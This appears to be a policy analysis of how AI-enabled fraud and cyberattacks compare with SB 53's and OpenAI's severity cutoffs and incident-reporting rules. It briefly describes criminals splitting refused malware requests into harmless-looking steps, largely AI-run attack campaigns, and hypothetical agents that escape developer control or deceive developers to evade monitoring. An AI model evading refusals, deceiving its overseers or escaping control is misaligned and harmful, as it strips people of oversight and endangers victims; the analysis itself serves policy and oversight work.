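Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the model on a harder target, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The result fits OpenAI's ratings and is good evidence of a real difference in ability. But the simulated company has no patients or customers, so the test can't measure how much harm a real break-in would do.

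AISI also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, which was the right way to measure ability but makes the results a poor guide to the risk from the public version. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol. The 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse is not comparable to the 1.5% exposure target, because the two figures measure different things. Most criminals are less skilled than OpenAI's testers, and the company has further safeguards behind the refusals, but a determined attacker can keep trying.

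A developer might not need a test that predicts the size of the harm if smaller harms give enough warning. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, at least when the developer runs the model on its own servers and can withdraw it. After a few $10 million attacks, the developer could restrict access before anyone attempted a $10 billion one. This approach wouldn't work for a model whose weights are public. It also requires the developer to find out about the smaller attacks, and the victims may not know that the attacker used AI, let alone which company's model it was.

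## Fraud losses that fall below the line

Fraud is the clearest case of a harm that is huge in total but small each time it happens. In 2024, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints reporting $16.6 billion in losses, a total that Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound. The average loss was about $19,300 per complaint. SB 53's cutoff is $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, so one incident would have to cause about 52,000 losses of that size to reach it.

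The numbers rose in 2025. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses at $20.877 billion over 1,008,597 complaints, or $20,699 each:

$1 billion ÷ $20,699 ≈ 48,300 complaints.

At that rate, Americans reported another $1 billion in losses every two and a half weeks. The report also includes the FBI's first separate count of complaints that mention AI.

| Complaints | Number | Total losses | Average loss | Average complaints needed to reach $1 billion |
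|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2024 | 859,532 | $16.6 billion | $19,300 | 51,800 |
| All, 2025 | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 | 48,300 |
| Online fraud, 2025 | 452,868 | $17.7 billion | $39,100 | 25,600 |
| Investment scams, 2025 | 72,984 | $8.6 billion | $118,500 | 8,400 |
| Complaints that mention AI, 2025 | 22,364 | $893 million | $39,900 | 25,000 |

The third row is a better guide to fraud than the first two, which include complaints about harassment, data breaches and phishing messages that often cost the recipient little or nothing. But even for investment scams, which have a much higher average loss, a single incident would need thousands of victims to reach SB 53's cutoff. Losses from all the complaints that mentioned AI in 2025 add up to $107 million less than that cutoff, so one AI-run campaign with the same average loss would need more victims than there were AI-related complaints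 that year.

These losses are still serious for the victims. People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of the complaints that mentioned AI and lost $352 million, an average of about $112,000 per complaint. Many retired people can't earn that money back.

### Three frauds that used AI

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer. According to the South China Morning Post, it told him to carry out a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reported that he was suspicious but set his doubts aside after a video call with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake. A police officer told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that the criminals had imitated the real people using video and audio found on YouTube. The employee made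 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, totaling $25.6 million.

The 15 transfers were probably one incident, since they all resulted from one deception of one company. It would still take 40 frauds of the same size to exceed $1 billion.

In a more recent case involving many companies, federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges in November 2026 against three people accused of using AI to imitate executives' voices. According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), a fake chief executive would ask an employee for help with a confidential deal, then send the employee to someone posing as a lawyer from a large international firm, who made the deal seem real. Prosecutors say this cost companies more than $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. The six losses that ABC News lists range from $2.7 million, at a bank in Rhode Island, to $11.6 million,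 at a British financial technology company. Even if all the losses counted together, the group would have needed about 13 years at the same pace to reach $1 billion.

The third case comes closer to California's cutoff because the money came from large public and private insurance plans. The Justice Department's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (2025) describes charges against five people over $703 million in false claims to Medicare, the U.S. health program mainly for older people, and to private plans that provide Medicare benefits. The defendants allegedly used AI to fake recordings of patients agreeing to receive medical products. Others then billed for products and tests patients didn't need or never received. The plans paid about $418 million.

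| Fraud | Loss | Share of California's $1 billion | Share of $200 billion, the lowest reading of OpenAI's cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arup video call | $25.6 million | 2.6% | 0.01% |
| Imitated executives (alleged) | $129 million | 13% | 0.06% |
| Fake Medicare recordings (alleged) | $418 million | 42% | 0.2% |

### What SB 53 includes and excludes

SB 53 does not exclude fraud as such. Its list of crimes includes "theft by false pretense", which describes all three cases well, and extortion, which would cover blackmail with AI-made nude images.

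The requirement that the model act without meaningful human oversight excludes most of today's fraud. In all three cases, people seem to have chosen the targets, run the deception and collected the money. SB 53 also covers only frontier models, and a specialized program that clones a voice or swaps a face probably isn't one. The Arup fraud might therefore have fallen outside the law even if no human had directed it.

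Some scams are already partly automated. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that posed as a dating agency and targeted young men in Indonesia. Its members typed some prompts into ChatGPT themselves and also used an automated AI chatbot to talk to victims. If a chatbot like this flirts with a victim for a week without anyone reading the messages, it is arguably deceiving him without meaningful oversight. But if a person then arranges the payment, a developer could argue that the model never completed a theft by itself.

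As criminals automate more of this work, the rule on human oversight will exclude fewer scams. The single-incident rule will then matter more, because automation makes it easier to defraud many people but doesn't increase how much each person can lose.

A scam could also reach the cutoff through its effect on people, if lasting psychological harm counts as serious injury. The FBI describes cryptocurrency investment scams as "often devastating" and mentions emotional distress as well as lost money. At the average reported loss for these scams, about $117,000, 51 victims would lose a total of about $6 million, which is less than 1% of the dollar threshold. If all 51 suffered lasting psychological harm, the scam might still meet the casualty threshold, provided the harm came from a single incident.

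### Whether a campaign is one incident

Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to raise as much money as it can. Over a weekend, the agent calls hundreds of thousands of people in the cloned voices of their relatives, and 26,000 of them send it $40,000 each, for a total of $1.04 billion. Nobody supervised the calls, so whether this is a catastrophe under SB 53 depends mostly on whether the losses count as one incident or 26,000.

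The best reason to count the fraud as one incident is that nobody made a new decision between the first victim and the last. One instruction caused all the losses, and one effective safeguard could have prevented them. Prosecutors also add up losses this way. They charged the three people accused of imitating executives with conspiracy and gave a single total for all the victims, although CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* (2026) reports that the group targeted thousands of companies.

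Counting each victim separately would also make the result depend on where people keep their money. The same 26,000 people could lose the same $1.04 billion in one theft from an exchange, which would clearly meet the cutoff. In 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost $1.5 billion in a hack that the FBI blamed on North Korea, although people rather than an AI directed that attack.

The calls can also be read as separate incidents, because the agent has to deceive each person separately and each person has a chance to hang up. In ordinary English, 26,000 phone calls to strangers in different cities are not a single incident, even if the same caller makes them all. Legislators also dropped "scheme, or course of conduct" from SB 53, a phrase that would have covered a campaign more clearly. The comparison with criminal charges is also weaker than it looks, because a conspiracy is an agreement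 between people that can last for years and include many separate events.

Making a campaign reportable only when its total losses pass $1 billion also raises a practical problem. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but it can see only what happens on its own systems. It might find a suspicious agent without knowing whether the victims had lost $10 million or $1 billion, and it might not learn that the total had passed $1 billion until banks and police added up the losses months later.

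The weekend campaign can reasonably count as one incident because it was fast and continuous. That is much harder to argue for a group that works for 20 months, picks new targets as it goes and changes its methods when they stop working. Most large frauds look more like the second case.

The Justice Department's largest health care fraud case, Operation Gold Rush, shows that much also depends on how the loss is counted. The department does not mention any use of AI in the fraud. One organization allegedly bought dozens of medical supply companies and used the stolen identities of over a million Americans to submit $10.6 billion in false claims to Medicare. Data analysts noticed the unusual billing, so Medicare paid only about $41 million of the $4.45 billion it was scheduled to pay. Private insurers that supplement Medicare paid about $900 million. If an unsupervised AI agent had done the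 same thing, a court might well treat it as one incident, since a few large payers lost nearly all the money. But SB 53 counts property that is damaged or lost, which here means the money paid rather than the amount claimed. The payments come to about $941 million, just short of the $1 billion cutoff.

### How developers handle fraud

Developers mostly deal with fraud after they release a model and outside their frontier safety frameworks. Meta's 2025 framework was a partial exception, since it listed large-scale scams among the outcomes the company wanted to prevent. OpenAI has never made fraud a tracked category, so it relies on usage policies that forbid it, bans on accounts that break those policies, and public reports of its investigators' findings.

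OpenAI (2025) said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including hackers, government surveillance and covert influence campaigns as well as scams. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes bans on groups that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company banned accounts whose users had posed as law firms and U.S. officials. That summer, it also banned a criminal organization in Southeast Asia that ran romance, investment and gambling scams. The group used ChatGPT to invent people, translate conversations and help with its internal operations, according to Bîzgă's *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks* (2026). OpenAI also found signs that some of the scammers were victims of human trafficking.

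It is hard to know how much fraud these bans prevent. One network might have ten victims and another ten thousand, so the number of networks banned is a poor measure of harm. A banned group can open new accounts or switch to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that criminals and other "threat actors" may use different models for different parts of their work. Bans also can't stop anyone from using a model whose weights are public.

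OpenAI argues that its products do more to prevent fraud than to cause it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, the company said people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times more often than they use it to run them. This is encouraging, but the comparison counts uses rather than money. A customer might ask about one suspicious text message, while a criminal might ask for a script and send it to 5,000 people. OpenAI can also count only the scams it recognizes.

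OpenAI's October 2025 report says criminals "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and do not gain new offensive abilities from its models. But speed can matter a great deal in fraud. The FBI says investment scammers use AI to quickly produce thousands of conversations that each look different to the recipient. If a gang can talk to ten times as many people with the same staff, its total takings may rise sharply even though the trick is old and no victim loses more than before.

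### What developers can measure before release

Before release, a developer can test how often a model refuses to write a fake bank message, imitate a real person's voice or keep up a false identity through a long conversation. These tests are useful, but many of scammers' requests look innocent. Someone who asks for a friendly message in Indonesian might be a scammer or might be writing to a partner. A model that refused all such requests would turn away many honest users.

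Criminals can also divide a forbidden task into harmless pieces. In one case in the October 2025 report, ChatGPT refused Russian-speaking users' direct requests for malware, and they then asked for help with the code step by step. A scammer could do the same with a fake investment website, asking for the design in one conversation and the customer reviews in another.

After release, the developer can look for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as one account that writes as 30 different women and asks all their admirers for money. It can then ban the account and warn other companies, but it usually won't know how much the victims lost, because the payment records are held by banks, which don't see the prompts. Connecting the payments to the prompts generally takes a complaint, a police investigation or an agreement to share data.

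The Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* announces that the government had restrained $700 million in cryptocurrency and seized 503 scam websites. The dollar figure gives a better idea of the money involved than a list of banned accounts, but these actions come after many of the victims have already paid.

### How much of the fraud AI causes

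The FBI's $893 million is the best official American figure for losses connected to AI, but the FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if the information in it merely "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The total could therefore include the losses of a man who gave his savings to a website selling a nonexistent "AI trading robot", even if the criminals never used AI. The effect on the total may be large, because investment scams make up $632 million of it.

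The error can also go the other way, since a victim may not realize that a machine wrote the messages or spoke on the phone. The FBI notes that reported investment losses totaled more than $8 billion, and it concludes that many victims didn't realize how far AI was involved. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* also notes the gap between this total and the investment losses reported as involving AI. The FBI's conclusion may well be right, but the gap is weak evidence for it, because it would be just as large if most investment scammers didn't use AI.

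The FBI's breakdown of AI-related complaints by type of crime adds up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million, well below its headline figures, perhaps because some complaints have no assigned type. The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately in 2025, so its data can't yet show whether AI-related fraud is growing. Total reported losses grew by about $4.3 billion that year, nearly five times the losses in all complaints that mentioned AI.

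All these figures leave out victims who never report the fraud, perhaps because they are ashamed or think the police can't help. AARP, an American organization for older people, says reported losses are probably only a fraction of the real total. Some reported losses may also be overstated. The FBI recorded complaints of $1.4 billion in losses to "recovery scams", in which criminals offer to get back money a victim has already lost, but it warns that this sum may include losses from the earlier fraud.

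Even better reporting would not show how much difference AI made. In the Medicare case, the defendants allegedly got patients' details through theft and deceptive marketing, then used AI to make fake recordings of the patients giving consent. Without AI, they might have taken nothing, or they might have hired actors to make the recordings and taken the same $418 million.

An invented example shows how far apart the possible answers can be. Suppose criminals used AI in half of the $17.7 billion of online fraud that Americans reported in 2025, and that it increased their takings by 25%. The losses that involved AI would be:

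0.5 × $17.7 billion = $8.85 billion.

Without AI, the same criminals would have taken $8.85 billion ÷ 1.25 = $7.08 billion, so AI added:

$8.85 billion − $7.08 billion = $1.77 billion.

The first figure is about ten times the FBI's count and the second is about twice as large, although both describe the same crimes. A developer would need its own model's share of the $1.77 billion, which would be smaller still. To calculate that share, it would have to know which models the criminals used and what they would have done without them.

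## Local infrastructure damage and cyberattacks that fall below the line

Most fraud stays below California's cutoff because it takes a little from each of many victims. A cyberattack on infrastructure can do all its damage in one incident, by stopping a factory, a hospital laboratory or a fuel pipeline. But even in the most expensive attacks, most of the losses come from downtime and missed sales, which SB 53 probably doesn't count as property damage.

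### Well-known attacks and the two cutoffs

The table compares seven events with the numerical thresholds in SB 53 and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. AI had no known part in the first six, and its role in the seventh, the attacks on water systems, is unclear. The comparison covers only the size of the harm and ignores SB 53's other requirements.

| Event | Cost estimate | Who made it | Above SB 53's numbers? | Above OpenAI's numbers? |
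|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion worldwide | White House | Probably | No |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | About $3.1 billion to its owner | UnitedHealth Group, the owner | Unclear | No |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) in the UK | Cyber Monitoring Centre | Probably not | No |
| Synnovis, 2024 | £100 million to £1 billion | Cyber Monitoring Centre | Probably not | No |
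| Marks & Spencer and Co-op, 2025 | £270 million to £440 million | Cyber Monitoring Centre | No | No |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | $4.4 million ransom, with no authoritative total | The company | Probably not | No |
| U.S. water systems, 2026 | No known total | None | No, on the harm reported so far | No |

NotPetya, a destructive program that the U.S. government blamed on Russia's military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time, later told *Wired* that a White House assessment had put the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya made data on infected computers permanently unreadable, so its victims lost property as well as sales. If more than a tenth of the $10 billion was ruined data and equipment, the attack passes California's $1 billion cutoff. It would take 20 attacks of that size to reach $200 billion, the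 lowest reading of OpenAI's cutoff.

The attack on Change Healthcare, which processes payments for American hospitals and pharmacies, is harder to classify. UnitedHealth reported that the attack cost it about $3.1 billion in 2024, including about $2.2 billion for the response. Most of the rest was lost business. SB 53 doesn't specify whether response costs count as property damage. If rebuilding damaged systems counts and cost more than $1 billion, the attack meets the cutoff. If the money went mainly to investigators, lawyers and help for customers, it probably doesn't.

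Hackers forced the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover to halt production for weeks from late August 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that estimates the cost of cyberattacks, put the loss to the UK at £1.9 billion, within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion (Wells 2025, Reinsurance News). The cybersecurity news site teiss converts the central figure to about $2.5 billion. That is well over $1 billion, but most of it came from lost manufacturing output, according to BusinessCloud.

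If lost output made up just over half the total, all other costs would come to at most £950 million, or about $1.25 billion, and four-fifths of that would have to be property damage for the attack to meet the cutoff. That is unlikely, because the other costs include the lost business of JLR's suppliers. The estimate leaves out losses abroad, so the worldwide total was probably higher, but those losses were presumably mostly lost production too.

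Marks & Spencer expected the attack on it to cost up to £300 million, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Even the CMC's highest figure for Marks & Spencer and Co-op together, £440 million, is about $580 million. The attack would therefore fall below California's cutoff whether or not lost sales counted.

Colonial Pipeline shut down its fuel pipeline for several days, and filling stations across the southeastern United States ran out of fuel. The ransom was clearly lost property, but it was less than half a percent of $1 billion. Nobody seems to have produced an authoritative figure for the wider cost, much of which came from late deliveries, higher prices and time spent in queues. OpenAI could count some of that as economic damage, but the damage would have to be many times the cost of NotPetya to reach the company's cutoff.

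### How the Cyber Monitoring Centre estimates losses

The British insurance industry set up the Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC) because insurers and their customers needed an independent judgment of how large an attack had been. The centre rates events on a scale from 1 to 5, like the one used for hurricanes. Computer Weekly's *Cyber Monitoring Centre develops hurricane scale to count cost of cyber attacks* reports that damage ranges from under £100 million in Category 1 to more than £5 billion in Category 5. According to Computer Weekly, the centre normally assesses an event only if it cost more than £100 million, affected several organizations and left enough data to study.

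The rating depends on the money lost and on the "affected population". IT Brew (2025) quotes a definition of this as the number of organizations whose UK operations lost at least £1,000, though some accounts describe it as a number of people. Under the quoted definition, a hospital counts the same as a small business, and patients who missed operations are not counted.

The CMC's staff estimate costs by collecting press reports, polling businesses and gathering data on canceled flights, data center outages and postponed medical procedures. They also talk to suppliers and to specialists who respond to attacks. They then build a financial model with a low and a high total. A committee of outside experts challenges the model's assumptions before choosing a category. The CMC uses six measures of cost, including lost business, emergency response, rebuilding computer systems and suppliers' lost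 business, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. It aims to publish within 30 days and leaves out slower costs such as lawsuits.

Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US* reports that the JLR estimate took four to six people more than a month of full-time work. JLR couldn't comment because it is a public limited company, so the team relied on public data and interviews with suppliers. The CMC has since said that it needs better ways to predict what victims will spend on rebuilding their computer systems. That spending is a small part of most totals, but it is among the parts most likely to count as property damage under SB 53. A California official could therefore have a good CMC estimate of the total and still be unsure whether an attack had passed $1 billion in property damage.

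The centre's idea of a single event is also probably looser than SB 53's. It combined the attacks on Marks & Spencer and Co-op, partly because one group claimed responsibility for both, according to CIR Magazine's *CMC assesses M&S-Co-op attack as Category 2*. It left out the attack on Harrods, which the same group also claimed, but Harrods said it had stopped the intrusion, so there was little loss to add. A lawyer applying SB 53 might count the Marks & Spencer and Co-op break-ins as two incidents, since the hackers had to get into each company separately.

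The CMC's early ratings show how poorly publicity predicts economic cost. In 2023, criminals attacked users of MOVEit, a file transfer service, and exposed the personal data of about 64 million people. The centre judged the effect on the UK economy close to negligible. It gave a higher rating, Category 3, to an accident in July 2024, when a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals.

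Category 5 starts at about $6.6 billion, nearly seven times California's cutoff but only about a thirtieth of $200 billion, the lowest amount OpenAI could mean. Some of the difference from OpenAI's figure arises because the American economy is roughly eight times as large as Britain's. An equivalent Category 5 event in the United States would start at around $50 billion, which is still a quarter of $200 billion. Ciaran Martin, who chairs the CMC's expert committee, thinks an attack by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that has prepared for attacks on infrastructure, would be a Category 5 event. Under OpenAI's definition, it might not count as severe unless it also killed or gravely injured thousands of people.

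### Attacks that used AI

Attackers now use AI often, but the published cases are much smaller than the worst attacks above. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online database, lists 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which somebody stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. Of these, 80 are from 2025 and 177 are from 2026, up to November 17. The database counts published reports rather than attacks, so some of this increase may come from better detection and more interest in the subject.

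The 289 cases also give some idea of how many attacks could meet SB 53's requirement that a model act without meaningful human oversight. AI assisted a human in 197 cases, was partly autonomous in 67, and ran the attack on its own in only 25. Most of the attacks would therefore fail the oversight test for cyberattacks, regardless of how much damage they caused. The cases are rated separately for AI autonomy and for evidence, and only 146 count as confirmed.

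In August 2025, Anthropic reported one of the best-documented campaigns, in which a criminal used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. If all 17 had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of California's $1 billion cutoff. Recovery costs would have added to that, but losses would have had to average about $59 million per organization to reach the cutoff.

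In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made a few important decisions. This comes closer to the autonomous attack that legislators had in mind, though the human decisions may amount to meaningful oversight. The known harm was stolen information, and Anthropic reported no deaths or physical damage.

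The attacks on American water systems in the summer of 2026 affected far more communities. Attackers targeted more than 100 systems in July alone, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that some utilities told residents to boil their water and switched to manual operation. By early August the attacks had reached at least 12 states but had not widely disrupted supplies, according to ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026). Michigan's state police knew of no effects there that threatened public health. Iran was the main suspect, but officials had not confirmed its involvement.

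The U.S. cybersecurity agency CISA and several other agencies warned in August that hackers were using AI-generated tools against industrial controllers in water, energy and other sectors. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI describes the activity in that warning as mainly scouting and testing rather than confirmed destructive attacks. AI may have helped with the wider campaign without having caused any of the boil-water notices.

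Around the same time, hackers whom The Telegraph linked to Iran broke into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) notes that the shutdown didn't affect Britain's wider power supply and that the type of plant was still unknown. Nobody has said publicly whether the hackers used AI. The shutdown was also much less severe than the four-day regional blackout in the grid example, because other plants can replace the power lost from a single plant.

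Aside from the Hugging Face break-in, the clearest AI-assisted cases involve theft and extortion rather than damaged infrastructure. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that most of the capability in recent state-backed incidents came from exploiting known weaknesses, not from autonomous AI (Hinton, 2026, *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses*). But the agency also considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware against British power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028 (Poireault, 2026, *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*). An attack that closed one hospital for a week could be a serious local disaster and still fall far below both cutoffs.

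### Why local damage is hard to count

Synnovis processes blood tests for hospitals and doctors across London. When criminals attacked it in June 2024, hospitals canceled appointments and delayed procedures. The CMC's rating covers only the economic damage. According to press reports of National Health Service data, at least two patients suffered long-term or permanent harm. About a year after the attack, King's College Hospital's trust confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death.

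Three known casualties are far below 51, but the true number is probably higher than hospitals can confirm. A doctor reviewing a death has to decide whether an earlier test would have changed the treatment and whether the changed treatment would have worked. Most patients whose appointments were delayed will never get such a review. The year-long wait for confirmation also means that a developer deciding whether a similar attack met SB 53's casualty threshold would have had no confirmed death to count for months.

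Financial losses are also hard to count, because they spread beyond the company that was attacked and some are later recovered. The JLR shutdown affected more than 5,000 organizations, many of which had not been hacked. A parts maker might lose a month of orders, then win half of them back when the factory reopened. Analysts have to avoid counting those recovered orders as lost, or rescue money as a further loss. The British government backed a £1.5 billion loan to JLR, but the loan mostly covered a cash shortage caused by the attack, so adding it to the £1.9 billion would count much of the same damage twice.

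Leiserson (2025), in *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, writes that independent estimates of the cost of cyberattacks are almost nonexistent, partly because victims and the firms that help them gain nothing by pooling their data. Companies that do publish costs differ on which ones they attribute to an attack. One might include security equipment it had already planned to buy, while another includes only emergency repairs.

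The number of people affected by a cyberattack can be very uncertain. In April 2026, hackers broke into Canvas, an online education platform, and claimed to have the data of 275 million people. Public filings confirmed about 18,400, according to *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026). The attackers had a reason to exaggerate, but the filings are also incomplete because only 21 states publish the reports they receive. Neither number would help in applying a severity cutoff, because exposed data is not an injury and may not be a loss of property.

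Estimates also change as repairs go on. The CMC's range for JLR depended on how quickly the company could restore production, and the centre warned that the loss could be higher if the attack had significantly affected the technology that runs the factories. If engineers later found £800 million of ruined factory equipment, the attack would pass California's $1 billion property threshold, even though the original estimate of £1.9 billion had seemed to put it well below.

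### A town without water for a week

Suppose an AI agent, acting alone, shuts down the water supply of a town of 50,000 people for seven days. Schools and restaurants close, the hospital sends patients elsewhere, and the council brings in water by truck. If all this costs $200 per person per day, the total is:

50,000 × 7 × $200 = $70 million.

Suppose $10 million of that is for damaged pumps and pipes and the rest is for lost business and emergency supplies. The property damage is then 1% of California's cutoff. OpenAI would count the whole $70 million as economic damage, which is 0.035% of $200 billion. The town's losses would fall below both monetary cutoffs, as would those of a city of 500,000 with the same costs per person.

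The casualty threshold is easier to reach. Under California's cutoff, 51 deaths or serious injuries would be enough, or about one local resident in a thousand. A week without running water probably wouldn't cause that many if water trucks arrived quickly and the hospital moved its dialysis patients in time, but contaminated water could if people drank it before anyone noticed. OpenAI's cutoff would require at least 2,000 deaths or grave injuries, or one resident in 25. An attack that killed everyone in a town of fewer than 2,000 people would not meet it.

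An attack on many towns at once could pass the lower cutoff. If the same agent did this to 101 such towns, the property damage would be $1.01 billion and the total cost about $7.1 billion. The attacks would have to count as a single incident, which they probably would if the agent had disabled one supplier's software that all the towns used. That number of targets is plausible, since real attackers went after more than 100 water systems in a single month, although most of those attacks did little damage. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* reports that the United States has about 152,000 public water systems and that many are poorly defended.

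A rule based on disruption could include the town without putting a monetary value on the damage, depending on how much disruption the rule required. ITPro's *NCSC unveils new cyber attack classification system* reports that the NCSC's highest category of attack covers "sustained disruption of UK essential services" that leads to severe economic or social consequences or to loss of life. A week without water would ordinarily count as sustained disruption, but the effects on one town might not be severe enough for a national emergency.

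Latta's June amendment on critical infrastructure, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), has a similar problem. It includes "loss of operational control" over infrastructure, which would cover the agent's takeover of the waterworks. But the impact must be on security, "national economic security" or "national public health or safety", and the harm to 50,000 people might be too local to qualify.

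## Which reporting and liability rules apply on each side of the line

Below California's cutoff of $1 billion in property damage, a developer's legal duties depend on what the model did, whether anyone was hurt and which government's rules apply. For example, an AI agent that cut off a town's water for a week might do $10 million in property damage, 1% of the cutoff. If the agent had escaped the developer's control and one resident was hurt, the developer would still have to report the incident to the state, and the town might be able to sue for negligence.

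### Critical safety incidents in state law

SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define a "critical safety incident" identically, according to Arnold and Llerena. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the term covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
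- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count in a test designed to provoke the deception.

The cutoff of 50 people or $1 billion directly limits only reports of catastrophic harm. Weight theft and loss of control must be reported if even one person is injured, and the injury doesn't have to be serious. Property damage alone doesn't trigger a report of either. If an escaped agent destroyed $900 million of a company's records, the developer would not have to report a loss of control, but it would if the agent also caused a technician to break a wrist. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the duty as covering "injuries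 or damages", which is broader than the statute.

The injury condition works especially badly for theft. Suppose a foreign spy agency copies a model's weights in January and uses them to plan attacks. The developer doesn't have to report the theft until someone is hurt, which might be in October. The developer would also have to learn that the attacker had used the stolen copy, which ran on computers the developer couldn't monitor.

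Legislators added this condition in a late amendment, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) describes as limiting some incident categories to "those that actually result in harm". San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* lists the weaker duty to report hacking among the law's key problems. Arnold and Llerena argue that a government will usually hear about deaths and massive damage anyway, so a reporting law is most useful when it covers events that haven't yet hurt anyone.

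Even when an incident is reported, officials may learn little about it. California's form covers the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The public can't obtain the reports through a records request. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary without company names, so outsiders may not learn who was responsible for an incident.

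### What the FRONTIER Act bill would change

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, drops the injury condition for weight theft and loss of control. A developer would have to report the January theft even if the thief never used the weights. The bill keeps California's wording for deception and for harm from a catastrophic risk.

The federal bill also sets a stricter deadline. California gives developers 15 days after "discovering" an incident, so a company could argue that the 15 days haven't started while it is still investigating. The federal bill gives developers 72 hours after they learn enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Each day of delay would be a separate violation with a penalty of up to $1 million, so a report ten days late could cost $10 million. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports and sue over missing ones.

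The bill doesn't define "loss of control", and removing the injury condition makes the definition much more important. An agent that breaks into another company's systems has clearly escaped control, but it's less clear whether the term covers an agent that opens one forbidden folder and stops when told to. If it does, a large developer might send officials hundreds of trivial reports. Developers might report only the most dramatic cases if they can define the term themselves.

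Most fraud would still not have to be reported under the state laws or the federal bill. When a gang uses a model to deceive a bank's customers, nobody has stolen the weights, and the model is doing what its users asked. The deception category doesn't apply either, since it covers only a model that deceives its own developer.

### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act uses descriptions instead of casualty or dollar figures. Under Article 3, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

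- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A single death is enough to require a report. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds deadlines for the first report: two days for infrastructure disruption, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for a death and fifteen for other reportable harms.

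When the town lost its water, the disruption was serious, but the water came back after a week, so a developer could argue that it wasn't irreversible. The $10 million in ruined pumps and pipes is easier to count as serious harm to property, though a single ruined pump might not qualify. Because the EU sets no number, it can receive reports of much smaller harms than California's cutoff would include, but developers have to guess where "serious" begins.

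It is unclear whether losing money to a scam counts as harm to property under the EU rules. If it does, a few large losses might be serious enough by themselves.

The table compares four invented events. It assumes that the models and developers meet each law's coverage thresholds.

| Event | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act bill | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No report | Report | Probably a report |
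| An agent escapes its developer's control and injures one person | Report | Report | Report if the injury is serious |
| An escaped agent cuts off a town's water for a week without hurting anyone | No report | Report | Probably a report |
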